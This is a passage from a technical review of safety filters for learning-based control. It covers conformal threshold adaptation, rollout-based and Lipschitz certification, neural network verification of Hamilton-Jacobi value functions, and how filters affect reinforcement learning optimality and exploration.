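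| Exact check of the network | The system never leaves the claimed set | Often a network model | None | 6 variables |

### Adjusting the threshold in operation

A learned filter usually overrides at a fixed threshold, although its errors vary from place to place. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, move the threshold in response to recent errors. Their method, ACoFi, repeats four steps:

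1. The critic gives a value Q for the action. When the next camera image arrives, the filter computes the target that Q should have matched, using the discounted safety equation and the network's value for the new state.
2. The filter records how far Q exceeded the target, or zero if it did not.
3. It chooses an allowance q that would have covered a share 1 − α_t of the past excesses.
4. If the latest excess was larger than the allowance, α_t falls and the allowance tends to grow. Otherwise α_t rises slightly.

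The learner keeps control only if the value of its action exceeds a threshold that includes q. On a simulated car, the target error rate was 0.2 and the step size was 0.05. With these settings, each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when errors occur one time in five.

The proof needs no assumption about the dynamics. If α_t starts at 0.2, the share of errors over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. The bound is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 17 points after 100.

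An "error" here, however, is only a disagreement between the critic and its own training target, so ACoFi missed the danger on the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's simulation. Huriot and colleagues call ACoFi's guarantee soft and do not claim that the learned safe policy is safe.

Another test used a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. With a fixed threshold, the learned value was negative on 140 of 1,000 steps. With ACoFi and a target error rate of 0.1, it was negative on 20. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter. The step counts depend on the learned value, so they do not measure how many collisions the method prevented.

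### Rollouts from random states

Simulation gives a more direct test. Lin and Bansal draw random states from the set that a network classifies as safe, apply the learned safe policy from each one and count the failures, so the test covers both the set and the policy.

The first method, from *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), raises the threshold until a batch of rollouts contains no failures. If a share ε of the states above the threshold were unsafe, N rollouts would all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N. Claiming that 99.999% of these states are safe, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being misled by the sample, therefore requires about 3.7 million successful rollouts. One badly misjudged state can force a higher threshold across the whole state space.

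*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* removes that weakness by allowing k failures. Choose ε and β so that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta .$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the unsafe share were exactly ε. With probability at least 1 − β, the true share is at most ε. Lin and Bansal derived this inequality using scenario optimisation, which replaces an infinite set of constraints with random samples, and again using conformal prediction, which uses held-out samples to bound a predictor's future errors. They also proved that the common "split" form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation.

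In a problem with three cars and nine state variables, the stricter method certified 56% of the state space at 99.999% safety. Accepting 731 failures among 3,684,118 rollouts lowered the safety level to 99.974% and raised the certified share of the state space to 81%.

The rollouts can also improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrained it to predict each rollout's smallest margin and gave optimistic errors 1,000 times the weight of cautious ones. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, retraining raised the certifiable volume at 99.99% safety from zero to 19%.

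These tests assumed an exact simulator and no disturbance. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) added an opponent, a person crossing the road whom a simulated car has to avoid. The car is uncertain whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and where they are heading. The problem has 18 variables, including the car's beliefs about both, and the filter guards only against movements by the person that fit those beliefs.

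The opponent, trained to cause failures, learned to move ambiguously. Of 20,000 rollouts, 438 failed, which supports a safety level of 97.34% with 99.999% confidence. In 338 of the failures, the person had moved in a way that the car's beliefs ruled out. Hu then trained a classifier to reject starting states where this was likely, which were just under 5% of the total. Failures fell to 107, and the safety level rose to 99.21%.

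The bound applies only to that opponent. Hu describes it as a guarantee about a distribution of trajectories, not the worst case. A stronger opponent could cause more failures without contradicting the bound.

### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

A proof has to cover states that were not sampled. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses Lipschitz constants for this, which limit how fast a function can change. The task is to reach a target while avoiding failure, despite any disturbance within a bound.

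The program simulates the learned policy from one state without a disturbance and records the commands. It then asks how far from this path the system could be if it started up to ρ away and met disturbances of size up to D. If one step of the dynamics stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and a disturbance shifts the next state by at most L_d times its size, the distance after t steps is at most

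$$\Delta_t=L^{t}\rho+L_d\,D\,(1+L+\dots+L^{t-1}).$$

The program subtracts from each margin the largest change that Δ_t could cause. If the reduced margins stay positive until the system reaches the target, the recorded commands work from every state in the starting ball. This check does not use the learned value function, so an error in that function cannot invalidate the proof.

The bound grows quickly with the horizon. With L = 1.05, a disturbance that adds at most 0.01 per step and a starting ball of radius 0.05, Δ is 0.32 after 15 steps and 0.88 after 30. The bound is looser than feedback control would require because the recorded commands don't react to the disturbance. A second version uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation, to search a tighter set of possible states. It takes longer, but both versions ran at about 10 checks per second.

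In the largest test, which had 12 state variables, a small racing drone had to overtake another whose acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². The policy succeeded in 88.9% of simulations that started from random states in the learned set, and in all simulations that started from states certified by cone programming.

Li, Lee and colleagues then flew real drones from 50 certified starting states. They excluded a few crashes, which they attributed to low batteries and failures of the position-tracking cameras, and every remaining overtaking manoeuvre succeeded. The equations in the proof do not include either kind of failure.

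One check takes little computation, but covering a large region takes a great deal. Covering a 12-dimensional cube of side 1 with balls of radius 0.1 on a regular grid would take about 10¹⁵ balls. The method is therefore more useful for checking the region around the current state than for certifying the whole safe set.

### Checking the whole network

Formal verification can cover the entire learned set if the network is small, because the worst-case computing time grows very quickly with the number of units. In a ReLU network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. A solver can represent which case applies with a binary variable and the rest of the network with linear constraints. It then searches for a state that violates a safety condition. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds throughout the domain.

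Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, apply this to the safety critic. They require two conditions wherever Q(x, u) ≥ 0:

- The present state x is outside the failure set.
- After action u, some next action u′ also has Q(x⁺, u′) ≥ 0.

These conditions allow a chain of acceptable actions to continue indefinitely. Searching for the best u′ inside the proof would be hard, so a policy network supplies a candidate. If the network's candidate always works, a suitable action always exists.

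Training on counterexamples can shrink the safe set until it is empty. Li, Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by multiplying the outputs of two network branches, one for the state and one for the state and action together. Their verified sets were 10% to 33% smaller than the sets before the final proof. An ordinary network with more than twice as many parameters ended with an empty verified set on all four tasks. The tasks had three to six inputs, counting states and actions, and their dynamics were deterministic with no disturbance.

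*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) verifies a value function together with one fixed backup policy. A solver must show that every state with V_θ ≥ 0 lies outside the failure set and that the backup policy takes it to another state with V_θ ≥ 0. The proof holds only for a second neural network that imitates the system's motion under the backup policy. The theorem carries over to the real system if that network predicts the system's motion exactly within the certified set.

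Each proof attempt takes a lot of computation, so the program searches for violations first. A common method follows the gradient to individual bad states. Clement and colleagues use randomised decision trees to find boxes that contain violations, then sample new training data from those boxes. The table compares the two methods. The certified share is relative to the states from which the backup policy survived 100 steps. An ideal policy may be able to save more states.

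| Task (state variables) | Certified, gradient search | Certified, box search | Time, gradient search (s) | Time, box search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Small race car (4) | None in 150 min | 61.6% | – | 1,729 |
| Cart and pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

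The value networks had only two layers of 32 units. For comparison, the networks of Givens and colleagues have three layers of 512.

In a realistic simulator, the race car collided in all five runs without the filter and in none with it. With the backup policy alone, it collided in four of five. Those collisions do not contradict the proof, because the verified model held the width of the free corridor constant, whereas obstacles changed it during the runs. The filter also braked when the predicted state left the certified set, and the proof did not cover this braking. The car later avoided six obstacles on a real track, but this also depended on unverified parts of the system.

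Clement and colleagues suggest a margin to cover errors in the network model. If V_θ changes by at most 2 per metre and the model's error is at most 1 cm per step, the proof would have to show that the next value is at least 0.02 instead of 0. A similar margin could cover a bounded disturbance, but it would make the certified set smaller.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead verifies a neural state estimator. It computes V on a grid, including a disturbance, and uses network verification to bound the estimator's error when an attacker alters its camera images. The proof therefore doesn't rely on a neural approximation of V, but the grid still limits the number of state variables.

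### Training errors towards the safe side

Testing and verification are easier if training has already made dangerous errors rare, but ordinary training on the HJI equation may make them more common. Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, a Lipschitz function is never below V if it equals l at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation almost everywhere. The equation can fail only at the function's kinks, and any false solution they permit overestimates safety. The proof requires H to be convex in the gradient, and an adversary can make it nonconvex.

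ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, trains the network towards a subsolution and keeps the disturbance in the Hamiltonian. It builds in the terminal condition as Singh and colleagues did, but lets the network only lower the value:

$$V_\theta(x,\tau)=l(x)-\tau\,\mathrm{softplus}\big(N_\theta(x,\tau)\big),$$

where N_θ is the network's raw output and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. The condition V_θ ≤ l therefore always holds, and only the residual is left to training. The loss is the average of

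$$\max(0,\,r+\varepsilon)+1.2\,\min\{|r+\varepsilon|,\;l-V_\theta\}+0.15\,\max(0,\,-r-\varepsilon).$$

The first term pushes the residual to −ε or below. With this term alone, the network can classify every state as unsafe without penalty. The second term prevents that by requiring near-equality in one of the two conditions, as in the HJI inequality. The third lightly penalises residuals that are lower than necessary, which helps the optimisation.

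The margin ε leaves room for error. If the network misses its target by less than ε, its residual is still negative and V_θ is still a subsolution. Let V_ε be the exact solution of the inequality with this margin. Then

$$V-\varepsilon\tau\ \le\ V_\varepsilon\ \le\ V .$$

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original problem. For the lower bound, V − ετ satisfies both of the stricter inequalities, so it cannot exceed their largest solution, V_ε. With the ε = 0.02 used for the aircraft games and a horizon of 1, the margin lowers the value by at most 0.02, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. The bound applies to V_ε but not to a trained network that only approximates it.

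The same margin covers some error in the model. A network with r ≤ −ε everywhere remains a subsolution if the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε. For the quadrotor at 3 m/s, a loss of braking power changes H by about two thirds of the lost acceleration, so a margin of 0.15 would cover a loss of about 0.22 m/s². In tests on the aircraft games, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction. Collision rates stayed roughly constant until that fraction reached about ε.

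### A good set with a poor policy

The aircraft games can test both requirements because the grid solution identifies the safe starting states, from which a perfect filter would have no collisions. The table gives collision rates for Air3D and for Air6D, the same game in absolute coordinates. One pursuer turned towards the evader, and the other followed the worst disturbance computed from a DeepReach network.

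| Filter | Air3D, simple pursuer | Air3D, learned pursuer | Air6D, simple pursuer | Air6D, learned pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 9.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| ConDR | 0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every column and intervened about as often as DeepReach. Raising DeepReach's threshold could also eliminate collisions with the simple pursuer on Air3D, but DeepReach then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

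The Air6D result is more troubling because the evader still collided in 7.8% of runs against the learned pursuer, even though ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states and its value was at or below the true V at 99.4% of the sampled states. The three-variable and six-variable versions describe the same game over the same horizon, and ConDR almost solved the three-variable one, so the remaining collisions probably come from errors in the six-variable network's gradient, which the classification score does not measure.

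An ablation on Air3D separates the two requirements completely. The rows show what happened as Givens and colleagues added parts of the method.

| Training | Unsafe states missed | Safe states rejected | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.6% |
| V_θ ≤ l built in | 0.14% | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| Also a one-sided loss, first term only, ε = 0 | 0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| All three loss terms, ε = 0 | 0.21% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
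| ConDR (all three terms, ε = 0.02) | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0% |

In the third row, the network classified every state as unsafe, so the filter always used the learned safe policy. The evader collided almost twice as often as with no filter, even though the network missed no unsafe states and violated neither subsolution condition at any sampled point. The comparison principle still holds for this network, but its guarantee that the system stays where V_θ ≥ 0 applies to an empty set.

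The two larger systems had no adversary. No grid solution was available for either, so some starting states may have been impossible to keep safe. With three vehicles and nine state variables, the collision rate was 15.5% without a filter, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. With a 13-variable quadrotor, the corresponding rates were 8.5%, 8.1% and 5.2%.

Jang and Xiao prevent the empty solution differently, by maximising the network's value while penalising any residual on the unsafe side. Their network also takes nearby obstacles as inputs. An obstacle too far away to reach within the horizon cannot affect the result, so a network trained on small scenes can work in large ones. The network outputs the largest of four candidate values because the maximum of subsolutions is also a subsolution, whereas their average may not be.

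On a simulated car with three state variables, this network had no detected false negatives or collisions in nine kinds of obstacle layout. It failed only in crowded scenes, where more than six obstacles were close enough to matter and the program had to merge some of them. On a ten-variable quadrotor, the collision rate was between 0.004% and 0.16%, but with densely packed obstacles the network classified only 79% of known safe states as safe. Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness, because training only encourages the residual condition, and they include no disturbance.

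### What 99% of samples leaves open

To estimate δ, Givens and colleagues draw 200,000 random pairs of state and remaining time, sort the violations from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank 198,137. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of all pairs have violations no larger than this value. For ConDR, δ was 0.004 on Air3D and 0.158 on the 13-variable quadrotor. They raise the threshold by δT but do not call the result a formal certificate, because the comparison principle requires a bound at every point.

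The exempt 1% is large relative to the unsafe set, which fills 8.6% of the state space on Air3D and 7.4% on Air6D. A network that classified every state as safe would still be correct for more than 91% of states. One per cent of the state space equals 12% of the unsafe set on Air3D and 14% on Air6D. Because the samples are pairs of states and times, the exempt pairs could also be concentrated in time. If they all fell in the last tenth of the horizon, they could include 10% of the states there, which is more than either unsafe set fills. The bound does not limit the size of the violations among the exempt pairs.

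More samples can reduce the exempt share, but they can easily miss small regions in a state space with many dimensions. A box one tenth as wide as the state space along every axis fills a thousandth of a three-dimensional space, so about 200 of the 200,000 samples would land in it. In 13 dimensions, the box fills 10⁻¹³ of the space, so almost certainly no samples would land in it.

Uniform sampling also gives too little weight to the states where the filter acts, because a learner that earns more reward beyond the edge of the safe set keeps returning to that edge. The system could, for example, spend a fifth of its time in the exempt states, where the bound does not apply. An adversary makes this more likely by pushing the system towards states where the filter's response is weak.

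Lin and Bansal's inequality holds for any sampling distribution, so an engineer can concentrate the tests near V_θ = 0. Hu simulates the complete filter with its task controller, which weights states by how often the system visits them. That result holds only for the controller tested. A learning controller changes with every update, so old rollouts may no longer represent the states the system will visit.

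## What the filter does to exploration and final performance, 2019–2026

A filter also affects learning, because every override changes the data the learner trains on. On the 2019 flight that began with an untrained controller, overrides slowed the learning. Besides causing a temporary delay, a filter might leave the learner with a worse policy no matter how long it trains.

### Proposed and executed actions

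When the filter overrides the learner's proposed action, the next state and the reward depend only on the action the filter executes.

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall, and the filter limits its speed towards the wall to 1 m/s by choosing the nearest safe command. Proposals of 2, 3 and 5 m/s then have the same effect. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many learners train a reward critic, which estimates the future reward of each action, whereas the safety critic estimates a margin. A perfectly accurate reward critic's estimate doesn't change as the proposed speed towards the wall increases beyond 1 m/s, so a learner that follows the critic's slope gets no signal to slow down. It can still learn how fast to fly sideways. A switching filter replaces every rejected proposal with the safe policy's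 action, so the proposed sideways speed makes no difference either.

Overrides also concentrate the data. If the learner's proposed speeds have a mean of 0.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, 31% of them exceed the 1 m/s limit, and the drone flies at exactly 1 m/s each time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this pile-up at the boundary of the safe actions. With a switching filter, the data pile up at the fallback action instead. A filter that picks a random safe action after each rejection spreads the data evenly but makes the machine behave more randomly.

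The learner collects no data outside the safe set. This saves effort, since a policy that always runs behind the filter never has to act there. But the reward critic's estimates for those states are guesses, so the policy may fail if someone later removes the filter.

### Two states and two learners

A small example shows how much performance depends on whether the learner trains with the filter. A system has two states, A and B, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. At B, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the system at B. An unsafe action at B appears to give a reward of 2, but the filter replaces it with "back", which gives 0 and moves the system to A. The only action at A gives 0 and returns the system to B.

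With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at B is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 starting from B, and therefore 9 starting from A. Proposing the unsafe action once and staying from then on is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A learner that trains behind the filter learns this difference, stays at B and gets a return of 10.

A second learner trains without the filter, in a simulator that leaves out the failure. In this simulator, the unsafe action gives a reward of 2 and leaves the system at B, so repeating it appears to be worth 20. When engineers add the filter afterwards, the learner proposes the unsafe action every time the system reaches B. The filter sends the system to A each time, so the system oscillates between the two states and the learner earns 0.

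The two systems use the same filter and are equally safe. The oscillation resembles the quadrotor's chattering, but a gentler override would not stop it, because the second learner's estimates are wrong.

### What to record after an override

A learner stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the filter overrides an action, the learner could store either the proposed action or the filter's replacement. Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of record. The table applies each kind to an override at B, with a penalty of 1 in those that include a penalty. The third column gives the value the learner eventually assigns to proposing the unsafe action.

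| Record | Stored action and reward | Value of proposing the unsafe action | Suitable learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Unsafe, 0 | 8.1 | On-policy and off-policy |
| Proposed action with penalty | Unsafe, −1 | 7.1 | On-policy and off-policy |
| Executed action | Back, 0 | Whatever it was at the start | Off-policy |
| Both, with penalty | Unsafe, −1, and back, 0 | 7.1 | Off-policy |

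The action "back" came from the filter, not the learner's policy, so recording it would bias an on-policy learner's update. An off-policy learner can store it as an accurate record of what the machine did.

Storing only the executed action leaves the learner with no record to correct its estimate for the unsafe action, as the third row shows. If that estimate starts at 20, the learner keeps proposing the unsafe action. One remedy is to let the learner choose only among safe actions.

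Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of recording filtered actions in the training data, using a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane and five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and its reward was higher than the average of the unfiltered learners. Recording the executed action, alone or with the proposed one, helped only when the filter chose the nearest safe action, and lowered the reward when the filter chose a random safe action.

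### What a penalty on overrides changes

A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the gradient that aliasing removes. A proposal of 5 m/s towards the wall is then penalized more than one of 2 m/s, so the learner can gradually reduce its proposed speed to the limit.

A penalty also changes the objective, as Markgraf and colleagues point out. Most learners explore by adding random variation to their actions, and the penalty can then make it best to stay further from the limit. Without that variation, the learner could in principle propose the executed action itself and earn the same reward without a penalty. Suppose the reward equals the executed speed, the filter caps that speed at 1, and each proposal is 0.2 above or below a chosen mean with equal probability. If the penalty is the squared excess over the limit, the best mean is 1.2, and the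 executed speed is always 1. If the penalty is ten times as large, the best mean falls to 0.85 and the average executed speed to 0.825, a 17.5% loss of reward even before the penalty is subtracted.

Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues are consistent with this. With an on-policy algorithm, penalties significantly improved the results on two balancing tasks, where the safest states are also the most rewarding. The penalties slightly lowered the return on a navigation task where the shortest path runs close to obstacles.

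Another method builds the filter into the policy and computes how each change in the proposal would change the executed action. This doesn't remove the aliasing. In the drone example, the executed speed towards the wall stays at 1 m/s whether the proposal is 3 or 3.1 m/s, so the derivative is zero. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, for a class of algorithms with random policies, putting the filter in the policy or in the environment gives identical updates. With a deterministic policy, several runs failed to converge when the filter was in the policy. This didn't happen when the filter was in the environment, probably because a trained critic's slope is never exactly zero. Adding a penalty made the version with the filter in the policy competitive, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

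### The nearest safe action may be a poor one

The best-known objection to filtering comes from Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020). In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, they argue that if a learner ignores the filter during training, the filtered policy is generally not the best safe policy, even if the learner has found the optimal unfiltered policy.

The filter picks the safe command nearest to the original, regardless of its effect on the task. For example, a two-wheeled robot might have the cost (L − 2)² + 4(R − L)², where L and R are the wheel speeds. The first term rewards speed and the second rewards driving straight, so the best command is L = R = 2, with a cost of 0. If the left motor is safe only up to a speed of 1, the filter changes this command to L = 1, R = 2, which makes the robot swerve and has a cost of 5. The best safe command is L = R = 1, with a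 cost of 1.

Gros and colleagues proposed corrections. A learner with a reward critic can search the safe actions directly for the best one, which in this example gives L = R = 1. For policy-gradient methods, they derived changes to the update that make the estimated gradient correct for the filtered policy. They did not investigate how large the loss is without these corrections, but said it probably depends on the problem.

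Oh and colleagues cite this paper among the sources of a common belief that hard safety constraints limit what a learner can achieve. Gros and colleagues showed, more narrowly, that the loss comes from a mismatch between training and use, like that of the second learner in the two-state example.

### Training a drone with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of this mismatch on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. They used a predictive filter, but their changes to training would work with any filter. They passed every training action through the filter, penalized the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan.

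The drone had to follow a figure of eight, but the position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so no safe policy could follow it exactly. The highest possible return was 250. The table gives averages over five training runs per method. In the first column of results, every learner flew with the filter, even if it had trained without it.

| Training | Return with filter | Return with filter removed | Training steps that broke a limit |
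|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter raised the filtered return by 7% over training with neither filter nor penalty. The gain over training with the best violation penalty was only 2%, much less than the variation between flights (standard deviation about 14). The clearest benefit was that violations almost disappeared during training. The few that remained occurred because the filter's limits were slightly soft, so that it could always find a plan.

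The flights behind the unfiltered return of 222 broke the limits, so that figure does not show that filtering harms learning. The third and fourth rows show how dependent on the filter a learner can become. With a small correction penalty, the learner relied on the filter to stay on course and flew very badly without it. With a penalty of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the drone still broke the limits when unfiltered. The largest penalty lowered the filtered return, as the noise example would suggest.

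With all three changes and a penalty of 1, the learner passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as the learner with no filter or penalty. Each step took five times as long to compute, so the simulation needed about twice as much computing time. The saving in steps would matter more on a real machine, where each step takes time and causes wear.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie with controllers trained in simulation. With the filter on, the average return was 264 out of 375 for the learner trained with neither filter nor penalty, 312 for one trained with a violation penalty, and 316 for the best learner trained with the filter. Any learner with some information about the limits could therefore get most of the gain. They suggest that the gain over the first learner was larger than in simulation because the real drone's filter was more cautious, which made training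 without it less realistic.

### The filtered problem has the same optimum

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that training with a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. Let U(x) be the set of safe actions at state x, meaning those that keep every possible next state in the safe set. A perfect filter φ leaves actions in U(x) unchanged and replaces any other action with one in U(x).

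The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the learner may propose anything, and the reward and next state follow from φ(x,u). Let J(x) be the highest expected total reward from state x, with γ now discounting rewards. In the filtered problem it satisfies

$$J(x)=\max_{u}\Big\{r\big(x,\varphi(x,u)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x^{+})\,\big|\,x,\varphi(x,u)\big]\Big\}.$$

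In the original problem, restricted to policies that never fail, it satisfies

$$J(x)=\max_{u\in U(x)}\Big\{r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x^{+})\,\big|\,x,u\big]\Big\}.$$

The argument has four steps:

1. A policy that never fails can use only safe actions. Any other action has some chance of taking the state out of the safe set, and from outside no policy can rule out failure. The second equation therefore describes the best safe policy.
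2. As u ranges over all actions, φ(x,u) ranges over exactly the set U(x). It never leaves the set, because the filter's output is always safe, and it covers the whole set, because the filter leaves safe proposals alone. The two maxima are therefore equal.
3. The discount makes both equations contractions, like the discounted safety equation, so each has a single bounded solution. Since the equations are the same, so is J.
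4. A policy that is optimal in the filtered problem takes the same actions and earns the same rewards when it runs through the filter on the real system. It is therefore an optimal safe policy. A policy within ε of the optimum in one problem is also within ε in the other.

Training is safe because every episode starts in the safe set and the filter keeps the state there. The filtered problem is an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so an algorithm that provably converges on such problems also converges here if its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.

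In the two-state example, the first equation gives J(B) = 10 and J(A) = 9. Deleting the unsafe action from the problem gives the same values.

The theorem holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, so an abrupt override and a projection lead to the same optimum, although one may be easier to learn with. The result is also compatible with that of Gros and colleagues, whose learner does not train with the filter. Markgraf and colleagues had already proved that the optimum is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. But they did not require the filter to use the largest safe set, so their result does not compare the learner with the best of all safe policies.

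### When the filter is not perfect

The theorem's main practical limitation is that few real filters allow every safe action. Raised thresholds, hysteresis and limits on how fast V may fall reject some safe actions. The learner can then do no better than the best policy the filter permits, however long it trains.

An approximate V can violate either half of the definition, by letting an unsafe action through (a false negative) or by blocking a safe one (a false alarm). The harm from a false alarm depends on where it occurs. A few wrongly rejected states in the middle of an open room hardly matter, but the same number in a doorway can cut the learner off from everything beyond it.

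The theorem also requires the filter to stay the same. Suppose an engineer improves the filter and finds that the action it had rejected at B is safe, gives a reward of 2 and leaves the system at B. Repeating that action would give a return of 20, but the learner still estimates 8.1, so a learner that has stopped exploring will stay where it is and get a return of 10. If the filter learns during operation, the learner therefore has to keep trying actions the filter once rejected.

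The theorem does not limit how long learning takes, even with a perfect filter. Aliasing, concentrated data and long overrides can all slow the learner without changing the optimum.

### What an exaggerated disturbance costs

A filter can solve the HJI inequality exactly and still be too cautious if it assumes larger disturbances than the real ones. The theorem requires safety under every disturbance that can occur, while the learner maximises its average reward over those that do occur. If the filter also guards against disturbances that never occur, its safe set is smaller than the largest possible safe set, and the learner is optimal only among policies that would also stay safe under those disturbances.

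For example, suppose that in still air the quadrotor has to descend from a hover at 2 m to rest at floor level as fast as possible. The quickest method is to switch the motors off until the craft reaches the edge of the filter's safe set, then brake along that edge. The table lists the shortest time each filter allows.

| Assumed disturbance (m/s²) | Top speed (m/s) | Shortest descent (s) | Extra time |
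|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 1.04 | – |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.32 | 27% |
| 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 69% |

More training cannot recover this time, because the filter blocks the faster descents. Each increase in the assumed disturbance lengthens the descent by more than the one before. Allowing for a downdraught of up to 1.5 m/s² adds a tenth of a second, while allowing for 4.5 m/s² makes the descent more than two thirds longer.

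### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. A small wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive quickly round a circle in the other. A square wall enclosed the robot in both, and touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation. Each observation contained 72 numbers in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, far too many for a grid.

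Three learners used the same off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic. One had a rollout filter, one had a filter based on a neural value function, and one had no filter. Without a filter, a violation ended the episode, which discouraged violations because the robot could earn no more reward. A fourth learner used Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

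| Method | Violations during training | Return, goal task | Return, circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | Equal to no filter | Highest |
| Neural value filter | Some, but fewer than either unfiltered method | Equal to no filter | About equal to no filter |
| No filter | Many | – | – |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | Many | Much lower, but equal after longer training | Very low, and below the rollout filter even after longer training |

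The results agree with the theorem, but the test conditions were favourable. The rollout filter predicted the robot's motion with a simulator and could keep the robot safe by stopping it, since a stopped robot cannot hit anything. The tests also included no adversary.

Oh and colleagues chose the neural filter's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations. On a real robot, this search would cause violations. They also trained the safety value and safe policy beforehand for two million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task learner used. The violation counts exclude any failures during that stage, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on hardware.

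The filtered learner earned a higher return on the circle task because the unfiltered learner had not found the best policy. The filter could not have raised the optimum, since the unfiltered learner could have taken the same actions. High rewards there require high speed, which often sent the unfiltered robot into the wall and ended the episode. The rollout filter prevented these crashes, and learning was substantially faster. In the goal task, the direct route was often clear of obstacles, so the filter had fewer bad actions to remove and sped up learning less.

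### Learning on a real robot

When a controller trains on hardware, the filter also has to rely on a model that is partly wrong. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) put a filter around off-policy learners on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot. The filter starts from an approximate model and becomes more conservative where the robot's behaviour differs from the model in ways that affect safety.

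Lu and colleagues report safe learning on the robot with minimal human intervention. But the filter adapts, so the optimality theorem applies only once the filter has stopped changing, and then only relative to the actions the filter still allows.

### Returning to the start

A robot that learns alone also has to start each attempt somewhere suitable. If it ends an episode in a corner or with a flat battery, someone has to fetch it. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde et al., 2025) addresses this with a filter designed to avoid failure and return the system to a chosen region by a deadline.

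The value function V(x, τ) now depends on the time remaining, τ. At the deadline it equals the smaller of two margins, one for being inside the target region and one for being outside the failure set. Before that, the filter applies the command nearest to the learner's that satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}+\min_d \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \ge\ -\alpha(V),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is the barrier constraint with a clock. A drone that is 10 m from its charging pad and flies at 2 m/s needs at least 5 s to return, so the filter gives the learner much more freedom with 30 s left than with 6 s left. Begzadić and colleagues proved that a suitable command exists at almost every state from which the system can still return safely. If the system can also remain safely in the target region, arriving early is as good as arriving on time.

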